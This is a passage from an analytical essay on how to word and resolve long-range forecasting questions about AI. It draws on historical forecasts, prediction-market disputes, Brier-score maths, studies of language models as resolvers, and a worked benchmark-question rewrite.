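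Operations per second is the better measure, but it has weaknesses. AI chips do much of their arithmetic with less precise numbers, so a maker can quote a higher count for the same chip by choosing a lower precision. Extra operations also don't always produce more useful work. Bresnahan and Gordon complained in 1996 that increasingly complex software was using up much of the gain in speed and memory. The closest equivalent of a lumen-hour is a finished job, such as a particular film scene rendered to a given standard, for which the time or cost can be measured.

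### Chess bets and prizes

In 1968 David Levy, then the Scottish chess champion, bet the Stanford AI researcher John McCarthy £500 that no computer would beat him within ten years. The bet specified the result but not the method. The Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet* records that Levy won in Toronto in 1978 by defeating Chess 4.7, a program running on a mainframe.

In 1980 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin offered $100,000 to the makers of the first program to beat a reigning world chess champion. Experts on a 1984 panel could not agree whether a computer would ever beat the top player, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and its makers collected the prize. Deep Blue used special chess chips and examined about 200 million positions a second. If Fredkin had required an ordinary computer or a program that reasoned like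 a person, the prize would have gone unawarded or been disputed.

The bet also had the practical advantage that both sides had reason to settle it, whereas nobody has much reason to test Metaculus' Atari criterion. Levy saw no point in a formal match until 1977, when programs had become good enough. After that, Levy had money and a reputation at stake, and the programmers wanted to win.

Levy became a less reliable benchmark over time. After the first bet, Levy kept playing against programs, and the last match connected with the bet was against Deep Thought in 1989. Deep Thought had recently played Kasparov, while Levy, according to the Chessprogramming wiki, had not competed seriously for more than ten years. Beating Levy was therefore easier than it would have been in 1978. A question that compares AI with people should use a current champion or an up-to-date rating rather than a person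 whose skill may fade.

The chess prize question was clearly worded, but its answer was poor evidence of general intelligence. Many early researchers hoped that a program able to beat a master would teach them how people think, but Deep Blue won mainly by searching through possible moves and could do nothing except play chess.

### Reviews of old forecasts

Lighting and chess are hand-picked examples. Reviews of whole lists of forecasts give a better idea of how often wording fails over decades.

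In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. Albright had eight experts rate them for *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002). Kurzweil made another set of predictions in a 1999 book. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Armstrong recruited volunteers to rate the predictions for 2009 and also reported ratings from a separate group that Malo Bourgon organised on the website Youtopia. A 2020 follow-up covered the predictions for 2019.

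| Forecasts | Number | Judges | Wholly or mostly right | Judges could not decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener, for 2000 | 100 | 8 | About 45% | Not an option |
| Kurzweil, for 2009 | 172 | 9 direct volunteers | 42% | About 12% |
| Kurzweil, for 2009 | 172 | Volunteers from the website Youtopia | 30% | About 13% |
| Kurzweil, for 2019 | 105 | 34 | 24% | 10% |

The Kurzweil percentages are shares of individual ratings, while Albright counted a forecast as right if its average rating was good enough. Albright's scale ran from "Bingo" through "Not Yet" to "What?", with no way to say that a forecast was too vague. The judges had to rate vague forecasts like any others, so vagueness appears only as disagreement. Muehlhauser (2016) points out in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* that they agreed closely on direct satellite broadcasts to homes but split on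 "new techniques for keeping physically fit and/or acquiring physical skills". The futurist Andy Hines later scored the list alone and found that 49% had clearly happened and another 25% had come close, so counting the near misses as correct would raise the score to 74%.

Kurzweil counted far more of his predictions for 2009 as right than the volunteers did: 102 out of 108 in one count and 127 out of 147 in another. The different totals show that even the number of predictions is open to dispute. Armstrong's list has "intelligent roads are in use" and a remark that local roads are still mostly conventional as separate predictions, and one judge marked the first false and the second true. In the review for 2019, the 34 judges who rated predictions agreed completely on only five of the 105, all of which they rated false. The average spread of ratings on the five-point scale was 0.97. A spread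 of 2 would mean that half the judges chose "true" and half chose "false".

*Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* also set a rule for dates, instructing assessors to judge the world as it was in 2019 and ignore the pandemic. Without that rule, predictions that most meetings and teaching would take place remotely might have looked right a few months later because of the pandemic rather than better technology.

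Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for lessons in forecasts made at least ten years ahead. He found few, although Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, had set out to check at least 400 such forecasts for that purpose. Muehlhauser gives examples of vague forecasts but doesn't say how many there were. One from 1964 was for a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The internet met that description in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people. Other forecasts were clear but hard to check. Reviewers checking a forecast of the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000 found two sources that disagreed, one of which covered only people aged 15 and over.

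A forecast with an exact number can still become unclear if the place it describes changes its borders. Muehlhauser also lists six forecasts as precise enough to judge, and two of those depended on political units that changed. A 1987 forecast gave the share of women in "Germany" who would be registered as employed in 1990. East and West Germany united in October 1990, and women in the East were much more likely to have jobs. A 1967 forecast gave the installed power of the European Economic Community in 2000, but by then the Community's six members had become the European Union's 15.

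These reviews only partly support the lesson from lighting. One of the four best-rated items on Kahn and Wiener's list was cheap, high-capacity communication, "perhaps using satellites, lasers, and light pipes", which named a service and left the method open. One of the four worst was the use of nuclear explosives for mining and power, which named a method. But satellite broadcasting did well even though it named a method, and human hibernation failed even though it named a result. Whether a forecast comes true is also a different question from whether anyone can judge it.

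Naming the service may also make the forecast harder to get right. Wise (1976) found in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* that Americans had predicted the effects of technologies significantly less accurately than the technologies themselves. But Muehlhauser has argued that it is probably easier to predict what machines will do than how they will do it, since people have stronger incentives to reach a capability than to reach it in a particular way. The two views are compatible, because the cost of a given amount of light is a capability, and it is easier to predict than effects such as what people will do with their evenings.

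### Running the test on AI

AI has changed often enough since 2016 that the test cases can come from its own history. The drafts below are invented, but each would have seemed reasonable at the time.

| Year | Draft question | What changed | Likely result | Version closer to the service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | How many board games will one program play at champion level by 2022? | Language models overtook game-playing systems as the main route to general-purpose AI | Clean but misleading | How many of 50 listed office tasks can one system do? |
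| 2021 | How low will the best model's error in predicting text be in 2025? | Developers began training models to follow instructions and reason | Few published figures | How many of a set of new questions can it answer? |
| 2023 | What will a million tokens from the best model cost in 2026? | Reasoning models write long working before they answer | Clean but misleading | What will a correct answer cost? |
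| 2024 | What share of AI code suggestions will programmers accept in 2026? | Agents began writing and testing whole changes | Dispute over what a suggestion is | What will it cost to complete listed changes that pass review? |

The question about token prices repeats the mistake of pricing lamp fuel, but with the opposite result. Suppose a model in 2023 costs $10 per million tokens and uses 500 tokens for an answer, so an answer costs half a cent. A later reasoning model costs $2 per million tokens but uses 20,000, so an answer costs four cents. The price of a token has fallen by 80%, but an answer costs eight times as much. If the later model also solves problems that the earlier one could not solve at any price, there is no earlier price to compare, and the question's author has the same difficulty as a statistician pricing a wholly new product.

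The versions in the last column are harder to resolve. Someone has to choose the 50 office tasks, keep them out of training data and decide what counts as a correct answer. Reviewers may also disagree about whether a piece of code is acceptable, a problem that barely arises when measuring light with a meter. A question writer who can't afford reliable judges may do better to keep token price as the measure, state that it doesn't capture the cost of finished work, and ask a second question about that cost.

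### The problem of hindsight

Anyone who runs a back-test already knows what happened, so they can easily choose an old question that fails, find the word that makes it fail and write a version that works. Lighting is a popular example because its price fell so much, but nobody in 1800 could be sure that light would remain a useful thing to measure. Muehlhauser makes a similar complaint about arguments over long-range forecasting, in which optimists list predictions that came true and sceptics list those that failed badly.

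The objection rules out using a back-test to estimate how likely a draft is to fail. It matters much less when the back-test is used to find weak points. One real failure shows that a certain kind of clause can break, even if someone went looking for that failure. A pass is weaker evidence, because a question that still worked after the light bulb was invented might have failed after some other invention.

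Authors can also leave themselves less room to choose by writing their final wording first and asking a colleague to pick the historical changes. Or they can take a complete list, such as Kahn and Wiener's 100 items, and mark which ones name a method before looking at how much the judges disagreed. They should also include a dull case like nails, in which the product stayed the same. If a draft's extra definitions and exceptions would have made a question about nails harder to settle without preventing any problems, some of them are probably unnecessary.

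## Resolving a question whose terms no longer fit

A back-test can remove weak points from a draft, but some questions will still come due after AI has changed and their terms have stopped fitting. The resolver, meaning whoever decides the answer, then has six options. It makes sense to try them in this order:

1. Apply the wording, if it gives a clear answer.
2. Apply the author's evident intent, if the wording allows more than one answer.
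3. Use a fallback that the author wrote in advance.
4. Ask a resolution council, a named group that settles the question by judgement.
5. Give a partial resolution, such as 70% Yes.
6. Annul the question.

A fallback clause is part of the question's wording, so it overrides any argument about intent when its conditions are clearly met. It comes third because question writers rarely foresee the exact change that happens, and the resolver often has to decide whether the clause applies.

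### Wording or intent

Metaculus compares a question's criteria to a legal contract. Forecasters can't know what the author was thinking, but they can all read the same text. If the resolver doesn't follow that text, someone who studied the definitions may score worse than someone who read only the title. Forecasters will then spend less time on the subject and more on guessing what the resolver will think. Following the text also limits how much the resolver's own interests can affect the result.

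A dispute about the 2026 Super Bowl shows how traders who rely on a market's written rules can lose money. Kalshi and Polymarket both ran markets on whether the rapper Cardi B would perform. She danced and mouthed lyrics in the half-time show, without a microphone. According to Steptoe, a law firm, Polymarket counted this as a performance. Kalshi's rules excluded people who appeared on stage without singing or playing an instrument, but Kalshi found it unclear whether Cardi B had sung. It paid both sides the last traded price, 74 cents for No and 26 cents for Yes. A trader who had read the rule and bought No at 80 cents would have lost six cents a share, even though the text arguably supported No.

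One argument for resolving a question by its intent is that people who look up a forecast about AI mathematicians want to know about AI mathematicians, and may never read the definitions. Another is that after a category change, the fine print may not cover what happened, because its author had not imagined such systems. In that case, nobody could have gained a fair advantage by studying it, so the resolver has no careful readers to protect, and a literal answer mostly rewards luck in how old words apply to new facts.

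A question's wording can also conflict with its intent even when the fine print covers the subject. A Metaculus question asked whether Russia would order a "general mobilization" by January 2023, but defined the phrase differently from its usual meaning. Russia then ordered a partial mobilization, and Metaculus voided the question because the criteria didn't deal adequately with that outcome.

On balance, a resolver should follow clear wording even when the answer looks silly, and use intent only to choose between readings the wording allows. Evidence of intent, such as the title, the background text or the author's replies to comments, should date from before the event. If the literal answer would mislead readers, the resolver can score forecasts on the wording and publish a separate note about the question's intended target.

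Fixing the text while the question is open is better still, though it can slightly change the terms of bets people have already made. In *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, Nechepurenko (2026) counted 1,549 clarifications by market creators across 185,550 Polymarket questions. In 83% of the matches between a clarification and a market's request for an answer, the clarification came after the request opened but before anyone proposed an answer. Metaculus is most willing to clarify a question that opened recently, contradicts itself or leaves something unspecified. It requires stronger evidence from people who complain only after the question has closed.

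### Cotra's predictions for 2026

In January 2026, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra listed ten tasks. Cotra gave AI about an 80% chance of being able to do each of the first five by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for each of the other five. In August, Planned Obsolescence (2026) published Cotra's early scoring. AI had clearly done two of the tasks: it had finished a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem at that year's Mathematical Olympiad. Three others were hard to judge:

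- **A mathematics paper (20%).** The task was to write, from scratch, a paper that a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science could publish. AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with computer-checked proofs or counterexamples. But several people told Cotra that agents couldn't explain their research well enough to write the paper. Cotra had mostly been thinking about the mathematics, and judged the prediction "beaten in spirit".
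- **A children's party (80%).** An AI had to organise a birthday party for about 20 guests, including the invitations, food and decorations. It seemed able to do each part, but Cotra knew of no documented case.
- **A visual novel (80%).** From a one-paragraph prompt, an AI had to make a simple story game with two hours of play, as good as the worst ones that sell on the games store Steam. Some games there claimed to be almost entirely AI-made, but Cotra suspected that people had done more than write one paragraph.

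Cotra had written two fallbacks in January. If a task needed too much computing to test, friends who understood current AI would judge it. If the budget was in doubt, the AI could spend about as much as a person would charge for the same work. As of August, the six options would have given these answers:

| Option | Mathematics paper | Children's party | Visual novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Not yet, if AI can't write the paper | Unclear, because the text asks what AI can do, not what anyone has recorded | Unclear, because the games on sale may have needed more than one prompt |
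| Intent | Yes | Probably not yet, if the aim was reliable help in practice | Probably Yes |
| January fallbacks | Neither clearly applies | AI fails if it costs much more than a human organiser | A costly set-up is allowed up to a game developer's price |
| Council | Depends on whether members count the writing | Could easily split | Probably Yes |
| Partial resolution | Perhaps 70% | Perhaps 40% | Perhaps 75% |
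| Annulment | No score | No score | No score |

The percentages for partial resolution are only illustrations. The council row is also partly a guess, although Cotra did use two models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol, as a panel. Both models' answers were that AI had probably managed the visual novel. Fable's answer on the party was that it had probably happened without publicity, while Sol's was that it had not happened yet. Cotra leaned towards Sol's answer and recorded the result as unclear.

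For the party and the visual novel, collecting more evidence would be better than any of the six options. Cotra's deadline was 31 December, so there was time to give an agent the one-paragraph prompt and let some players try the game. The mathematics paper was harder to settle because people disagreed about what the task included, but one well-written paper produced by AI alone before the deadline would end the disagreement.

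The rulings on these three predictions could change Cotra's average Brier score over all ten by as much as 0.18. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the answer is Yes and 0.64 if it is No, and a 20% forecast scores the reverse. The three scores would therefore total 0.12 under the most favorable rulings and 1.92 under the least favorable. Cotra leaned against the original forecasts on the mathematics paper and the party, which is reassuring, but readers can't rely on every author to do the same.

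A resolver should always work from a question's original text, because even an honest author's later account of it can change the terms. One January prediction was that AI would probably not match "a top player" at Slay the Spire 2. The August version compares AI with a top player who has been playing for 50 hours, which is an easier standard. The change did not affect the result, because the agents were still far behind.

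### What annulment does to a forecast

If a question is more likely to be annulled after one answer than the other, the possibility of annulment changes the forecast people should give, even though nobody gains or loses points when a question is annulled.

Suppose p is the chance of Yes, a is the chance of annulment if the answer is Yes, and b is the chance of annulment if it is No. Annulled questions score zero. A forecaster who reports the probability q then has an expected Brier score of

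p(1 − a)(1 − q)² + (1 − p)(1 − b)q².

Annulled cases add nothing, whatever the forecaster reports. Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives the lowest, and therefore best, expected score:

q = p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)(1 − b)].

This is the probability of Yes given that the question survives. The same holds for any proper scoring rule, meaning one under which forecasters do best by reporting what they believe.

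For example, suppose Yes has a 60% chance, and the resolver annuls 50% of Yes outcomes and 10% of No outcomes:

| | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Question survives | 30% | 36% |
| Resolver annuls it | 30% | 4% |

The best forecast is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.36), or about 45%. A reader who takes this as the chance of the event will think the event is more likely not to happen, although the forecasters believe it probably will. The scoring rule counts only surviving questions, so the forecasters aren't being dishonest.

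The bias could easily run this way for AI. Rapid progress makes many Yes answers more likely and also makes companies more likely to redesign their products, tests and safety ratings. Forecasts on questions that might be annulled would then understate the chance of rapid progress. If the resolver annuls Yes and No outcomes equally often, the distortion disappears. If every No would be annulled, the best forecast is 100%, however unlikely the event is. Metaculus' rule about No answers prevents this problem.

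A companion question on whether the resolver will annul the first one helps only a little. In the example, its forecast would be 34%. Combined with the 45% forecast on the first question, this gives a 30% chance that the first question resolves Yes. The event could happen in none or all of the annulled cases, so its probability could be anywhere from 30% to 64%. To recover the 60%, a reader also needs to know what share of the annulled cases would have been Yes.

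Other ways of treating the same unclear cases give different forecasts, or different fair prices on a market:

| What happens in the unclear 34% of cases | Best forecast or fair price |
|---|---|
| Annulment | 45% |
| Payment at the last traded price | 45% |
| Payment of half to each side | 47% |
| Resolution as No | 30% |
| Resolution as Yes | 64% |
| Partial resolution at 88% | 60% |

Paying the last traded price, as Kalshi does, gives the same result as annulment. A Yes share is worth 0.30 plus 0.34 times its own price, so its price must be about 0.45. Nechepurenko notes that Polymarket's contracts can instead pay half to each side when the answer is unknown.

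Only partial resolution recovers the original 60%, because it resolves the unclear cases at 88%, the true share of Yes among them (0.30 out of 0.34). A resolver would rarely know that share so precisely, but an estimate of 80% would still bring the best forecast to 57%. Partial resolution is therefore better than annulment when the resolver has real evidence about which answer is more likely.

The platform also has to decide in advance how to score a partial answer. If the mathematics paper resolved at 70%, the platform could score Cotra's 20% forecast by its squared distance from the answer, (0.2 − 0.7)² = 0.25. It could also add 70% of the Yes score to 30% of the No score, which gives 0.46. For a resolution of r, the two methods differ by r(1 − r), here 0.21, whatever the forecast. Both therefore reward the same forecasts, but switching between them would make scores on different questions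 hard to compare.

### Who should decide

Every kind of resolver has a possible conflict of interest, and forecasters who disagree with a ruling have different ways to appeal.

| Who decides | Possible conflict of interest | Appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Platform staff | The platform's income and reputation | To the same platform, then perhaps a regulator or court |
| The question's author | The author's own forecasts or bets | To the platform's moderators |
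| Token holders | Bets on the market they are voting on | None on the facts once the vote is final |
| An expert panel | Members' employers and published opinions | Only if the criteria allow one |
| Language models | The model's maker may be a company in the question | To another model or a person |

Having staff resolve the question is the simplest choice, and the main drawback is the time it takes them. When Bosse and colleagues had an expert resolve questions with help from AI, each question took 13 minutes on average and up to 55. Metaculus can change an answer that its staff got wrong. On a commercial exchange, a losing trader may also go to a regulator. After the Super Bowl, a Kalshi trader who had bet on Yes complained to the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission and sought about $3,700. The commission emphasised that the exchanges write their own rulebooks, so an outside appeal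 may not achieve much.

Polymarket's token votes avoid giving the final decision to staff, but they have failed on clear facts. In March 2025, a market with about $7 million in trades asked whether Ukraine would agree to a US mineral deal before April. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang et al., 2026) recounts that someone proposed Yes before the countries had reached a qualifying agreement, and the market resolved to Yes despite a challenge. The paper explains that manipulating such a vote could be profitable because shares in the wrong answer cost almost nothing once the true answer is known. An attacker can buy those shares and then get voters to approve the wrong answer.

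*SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralised prediction markets, reports that five wallets controlled 45.6% of the votes in UMA, the token that Polymarket relies on, and thirteen controlled more than 65%, enough to pass a decision. Voters also have an incentive to agree with the majority, so they try to predict one another. This usually produces the right answer when the truth is obvious, because everyone expects everyone else to vote for it. When a question's terms no longer fit, no answer is obvious, and voters may follow the largest holders.

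Even familiar words cause disputes. In a market with more than $200 million in trades, token holders had to decide whether Ukraine's president had worn a "suit", and their answer of No led to complaints of bias. Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*, describes a dispute over whether an interim agreement met a requirement for "permanent" peace. Vigna (2026), in *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines*, reports a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's process is open to manipulation.

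Liu and colleagues propose a second stage, in which anyone could post a bond to have trusted reviewers check a vote. Voters who had supported a wrong answer would lose their stake, and the money would compensate the traders they had harmed. In simulations based on past markets, 99% of the markets the system accepted could attract enough voters with rewards of no more than about $120 under the main cost assumptions, and less than $500 under the highest. The scheme would probably have helped with the mineral deal. It would help less after a category change, because it punishes votes that are objectively wrong, and a question with two defensible readings may have none.

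Expert panels suit those questions better. Metaculus uses Resolution Councils of one or more people for questions it thinks could be among the most important 1% on the site. The criteria name the members, and Metaculus may replace anyone who becomes unavailable. A council can also judge how well AI could do on neglected tests, such as Montezuma's Revenge, if someone ran them. But forecasters then have to predict the members' opinions, which may change with the technology. Members should disclose any bets and employers, and the criteria should say how many votes decide the answer.

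Occasional mistakes in resolving questions matter most for unlikely events. Cotra gave a 5% chance that by the end of 2026 an AI system would outperform the world's leading expert in any field. Suppose a council is wrong 5% of the time, whichever answer is true. The chance that it answers Yes is 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.05, or 9.5%. The best forecast of its answer is therefore almost double the chance of the event, and half of its Yes answers would be wrong. A real council would probably make fewer mistakes about something so conspicuous, but a 5% error rate is realistic for less visible events.

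Metaculus' *Self resolving question methods* proposes resolving a question without a separate resolver, once forecasters are confident enough of one answer. This might work for a fact that nearly everyone eventually accepts. The main danger, as the proposal notes, is that forecasters might converge because they are copying one another.

### Language models as resolvers

Language models are by far the cheapest resolvers. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) cites an automated system from UMA that is about 90% accurate and costs roughly half a cent per question.

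Automated resolvers do well when a question's terms still fit. Bosse and colleagues used three agents running on Gemini 3 Pro, with Claude Opus 4.5 to break ties. The system matched the human expert on 96 of 100 questions, and they estimated its error rate at 4.9%, with a range of 1.6% to 9.8%. It was right on 95 of the 97 sound questions (98%). Its other two mistakes were failures to annul broken questions, the kind that most need a good resolver.

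One question asked whether a US government page would list any new road-safety grants during a certain period. Gemini, one of the weaker agents, answered after seeing that the current page had a "last updated" date within the period. Depending on its instructions, Opus either recognised that it couldn't verify the answer or found archived copies of the page from the right dates. The agents also struggled to confirm that something obscure had not happened, because finding no search results proves little.

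Kota gave three cheaper models the same search results and tested them on 1,189 Kalshi questions. The best single model was right 82.4% of the time, and a vote weighted by the models' confidence reached 83.4%. Voting added little because the models tended to make the same mistakes. When DeepSeek's model was wrong, Meta's Llama was also wrong 77% of the time. Letting the models debate reduced accuracy to 76%, because models gave up correct answers when a confident model disagreed. Human panels may behave differently, but it would be sensible for their members to vote before discussing a case.

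Agreement between the models helped identify the easy questions. On the 47% of questions where all three agreed with high confidence, they were right 97.9% of the time, which implies about 71% accuracy on the rest. Kota therefore suggests sending the rest to people. The weighted vote was right on 93% of sports questions but only 58% of questions about companies, and many AI questions are about what companies release or announce.

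Disputed questions are a harder test. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, gave five models 259 disputed Polymarket markets and let them search only for information from before the final decision. The models agreed with the eventual outcome in 71% to 90% of cases, but this does not show how often they were right. If token holders approved a false answer, as in the mineral deal, a model would have to repeat their mistake to count as correct.

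Wen and colleagues also asked models to predict from a market's rules whether anyone would dispute it. The best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers conclude that disputes come mostly from later events and conflicting reports. The models may also have been poor at spotting bad wording, but the result fits with the idea that many questions seem clear until circumstances change.

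All three studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so current models are probably better at finding evidence. None of the studies focused on questions that a category change had broken. Until a study tests models on such questions, a resolver can use them to collect evidence and settle routine cases, but should first ask them whether the criteria cover what happened. If two models from different companies give different answers to that, or if a model's maker stands to gain from the answer, a person should decide.

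## Writing the question, with three worked rewrites

A resolver facing outdated terms often has to settle something that the question's author could have settled in a sentence. Authors can make most of these choices in advance by working through nine steps. Take an author who wants to know whether AI will be able to do a small firm's bookkeeping:

1. State the target in one sentence that names no current product, test or method, such as "When will a small firm be able to hand its monthly books to AI?"
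2. Choose a proxy whose result would change people's minds about the target.
3. List what the proxy depends on: the system, the achievement, the test, the threshold and the resolution source.
4. Imagine at least one way each of the five could change or disappear before the deadline. A back-test can supply ideas.
5. Write a fallback for every failure that seems likely, and a general rule for the rest.
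6. Name the person or group who will decide the answer, and a substitute.
7. Ask two outsiders to resolve a list of invented outcomes separately, and compare their answers.
8. Publish the target sentence with the question and explain how the resolver may use it.
9. Set dates for checking whether the terms still fit.

### Checking the proxy and the wording

Question writers can test a proxy before they use it. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* proposes asking forecasters for the probability of a later outcome twice, once supposing the proxy resolves Yes and once supposing it resolves No. The "evidence ratio" is the gap between the two average answers divided by the typical spread among forecasters. In the paper's illustration, world economic growth above 15% a year by 2045 has a 45% chance if AI scores over 70% on APPS, a set of programming problems, by 2030, and a 10% chance if AI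 doesn't. With a typical spread of 14 points, the ratio is 35/14, or 2.5. The chance of such growth is 15% whether or not the Boston Red Sox win the World Series, so that proxy's ratio is zero.

The ratio reflects what a proxy means to forecasters today, and a category change can alter that. In the illustration, a high APPS score is taken as a sign that AI is strong at software engineering. But APPS problems are self-contained, so a model might solve nearly all of them and still be unable to maintain a large program. So it helps to ask forecasters how the proxy could resolve Yes without the target being met.

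The usual check on a question's wording is the clairvoyance test, in which the writer imagines handing the question to a clairvoyant, who must be able to say for certain whether events met the criteria. The psychologist Philip Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, calls a question rigorous if it passes, and Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* also recommend the test. One of Metaculus' examples of a failure is whether an AI will "exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators", because nobody has defined such a goal or explained how to recognise one. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* gives a simpler case, "Will Waymo expand to London?" The robotaxi company could issue a press release, get a testing permit and carry a paying passenger months apart, and the question doesn't specify which of these counts. Even "month" can need a definition,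 as Good Judgment, a forecasting company that grew out of Tetlock's research, argued after a disagreement on the television channel CNBC about Tesla's shares.

The test's weakness is that the question writer has to play the clairvoyant and can describe only futures they can imagine. The question about OpenAI's persuasion rating would probably have passed it in December 2024.

Two outsiders can find problems that the author missed by judging how the question would resolve under a list of possible outcomes. They should see only the text that forecasters will see, and the list should include an obvious Yes, an obvious No, a future in which little changes, and several in which AI has changed category. If the outsiders would disagree about a fifth of all plausible outcomes, five picked at random would include at least one disagreement 67% of the time, and ten would 89% of the time. Agreement is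 weaker evidence than disagreement, because both outsiders may share the author's assumptions.

Language models can do an inexpensive first review of draft questions. Bosse and colleagues had separate AI agents check each draft for quality, ambiguity and ease of resolution. After these checks and the removal of duplicates, they kept 1,499 of 14,073 drafts. Outside forecasters rated 149 of the generated questions and rejected 12 as ambiguous or otherwise flawed, so it is still worth having people read the questions.

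### Fallbacks, intent and reviews

If a question has no fallback, the platform's defaults apply. When a source closes, Metaculus looks for a functional equivalent and may annul the question. When a source changes its method slightly, the new figures count. After a substantial change, staff look for figures from the old method, then for another source with similar estimates, and annul the question if they find neither. These rules are reasonable, but someone has to decide what is "substantial". People could disagree about whether METR's move to version 1.1 was, and naming the version in the question avoids that dispute.

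The author should also say whether the question is about the source or about the fact that the source reports. According to a checklist for Metaculus moderators, the site assumes the question is about the fact unless the author stresses otherwise. When OpenAI's persuasion rating disappears, someone interested in the rating itself should accept No or annulment, while someone interested in persuasion needs another measure of it.

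Metaculus normally ignores a question's background text when resolving it, so an author who wants the target sentence to affect the resolution has to put that statement of intent in the criteria. The author also has to limit it to choosing between readings that the rest of the text allows.

At each review, the author checks the five dependencies and publishes a note on whether the proxy still tracks the target. A new version of the test or a new owner of the source is a reason to hold a review early. The author can clarify a point the text doesn't cover but should not change the existing terms. If those terms no longer fit, it is better to leave the old question running and open a new one alongside it.

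### How the risks add up

Suppose a question has a fixed numerical threshold that nobody can revise, which leaves four dependencies that could fail. If each has a 90% chance of surviving a year and they fail independently, the chance that all four survive three years is

0.9^(4 × 3) = 0.28.

If each dependency has a 98% chance of surviving a year, the whole question has a 78% chance of lasting three years. Raising that to 90% would require a yearly survival chance of about 99.1% for each dependency. If fallbacks rescue half of all failures, a yearly survival chance of 90% per dependency becomes 95%, and the question's chance of lasting three years rises from 28% to 54%.

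These rates are invented, but 90% does not look absurdly low next to the AI Digest survey. With four dependencies at 90% each, 66% of questions would stay intact after one year, and seven of the survey's 11 questions (64%) kept their terms for about that long. With so few questions, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 90%. A question can also lose its original terms and still be answerable, and the organisers voided only one of the 11.

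A category change breaks the assumption of independence, because it can change the system, the test and the source in the same month. Suppose each dependency still has a 90% chance of surviving a year, but some of the risk comes from a shared shock that breaks all four:

| Annual chance of a shared shock | Chance that all four survive three years |
|---|---|
| 0% | 28% |
| 5% | 45% |
| 10% | 73% |

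When failures happen in the same year, more years pass with nothing broken, so the question is more likely to stay intact. This is true only if the 90% already includes the chance of a shock. If an author estimates 98% from a few quiet years and leaves out a 10% annual chance of a shock, the question's chance of staying intact is 57%, not 78%.

A backup is also less useful if the event that removes the main source can remove the backup too. Suppose a question has a main source and a backup, each with a 90% chance of surviving any given year. If they fail independently, the chance that both are gone after three years is 7%. If they always fail together, it is 27%. A second chatbot ranking protects a question if the first website closes, but not if people give up chatbots for something else. At least one backup should therefore be of a different kind, such as a saved copy of the test or a named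 person's judgement.

### Two futures for the rewrites

Each of the three rewrites below is tested against the same two invented futures. In the "learning" future, developers stop releasing numbered models in 2028. Each instead sells a system that keeps learning from its users, so it changes every day and no two customers have quite the same one. In the "dull" future, AI in 2029 works much as it does now, but some websites have closed and developers publish less.

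### A benchmark score for 2029

LedgerBench is an invented test with 400 tasks. In each one, a system receives a small firm's receipts and bank records for a month and must produce finished accounts. In January 2027 the best system passes 6% of the tasks, and an audit puts the score ceiling at 90% to 95%. The original question is:

> What will be the best score on LedgerBench at the end of 2029?

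If the logit of the best score rises by 1.8 a year, the score will be about 93% by then, and faults in the test will largely decide the answer. At the same pace, a system would reach 60% in about 21 months, while the ceiling still mattered little. The draft also fails to specify the version, who runs the test or what counts as a system. The rewrite is:

> By the end of (a) 2027, (b) 2028 and (c) 2029, will an AI system have passed at least 60% of LedgerBench 1.0? LedgerBench 1.0 means the 400 tasks and the marking program saved in a public archive on 1 January 2027. Later versions do not count. An AI system is any software, including a team of agents, that produces the accounts without human help during the test, for no more than $5 of computing per task. The score is the average of three runs. Each run uses new names and amounts from the test's generator and starts with a fresh copy of the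 system, as a new customer would receive it. Any organisation except the system's developer may report a score. If nobody has reported 60% by 1 December of a given year, the named resolver will test the publicly available system that seems most likely to pass, and that result decides the year's answer. A Yes for one year also counts for later years. The question's purpose is to learn when a small firm could hand its monthly books to AI. The resolver may use that purpose only to choose between readings that the text allows.

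The question includes a cost limit because it asks about something a small firm could afford. New names and amounts make memorised answers useless. The resolver runs the test because the Montezuma's Revenge question has stayed unsettled for lack of anyone with a reason to run one. Testing would cost at most $6,000 a year (400 tasks × $5 × three runs), and the question's author has to secure that money before the question opens.

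In the learning future, LedgerBench's maintainers close their list of models and publish a harder test, LedgerBench 2. At the end of 2029 the best reported scores are 94% on the old test and 71% on the new one, and the original question could resolve to either score. The rewrite counts only scores on the old test and doesn't need a numbered model. This future also revealed a flaw in an earlier version of the rewrite, which required three runs but not a fresh copy of the system for each, so a system that kept learning could have used the first run as practice for the others.

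In the dull future, progress stops at 45% and the website closes in 2028. Whoever resolves the original question has only an old page and can't tell whether a later system did better. Under the rewrite, the resolver runs the saved copy each December and answers No all three times.

### A milestone with a method clause

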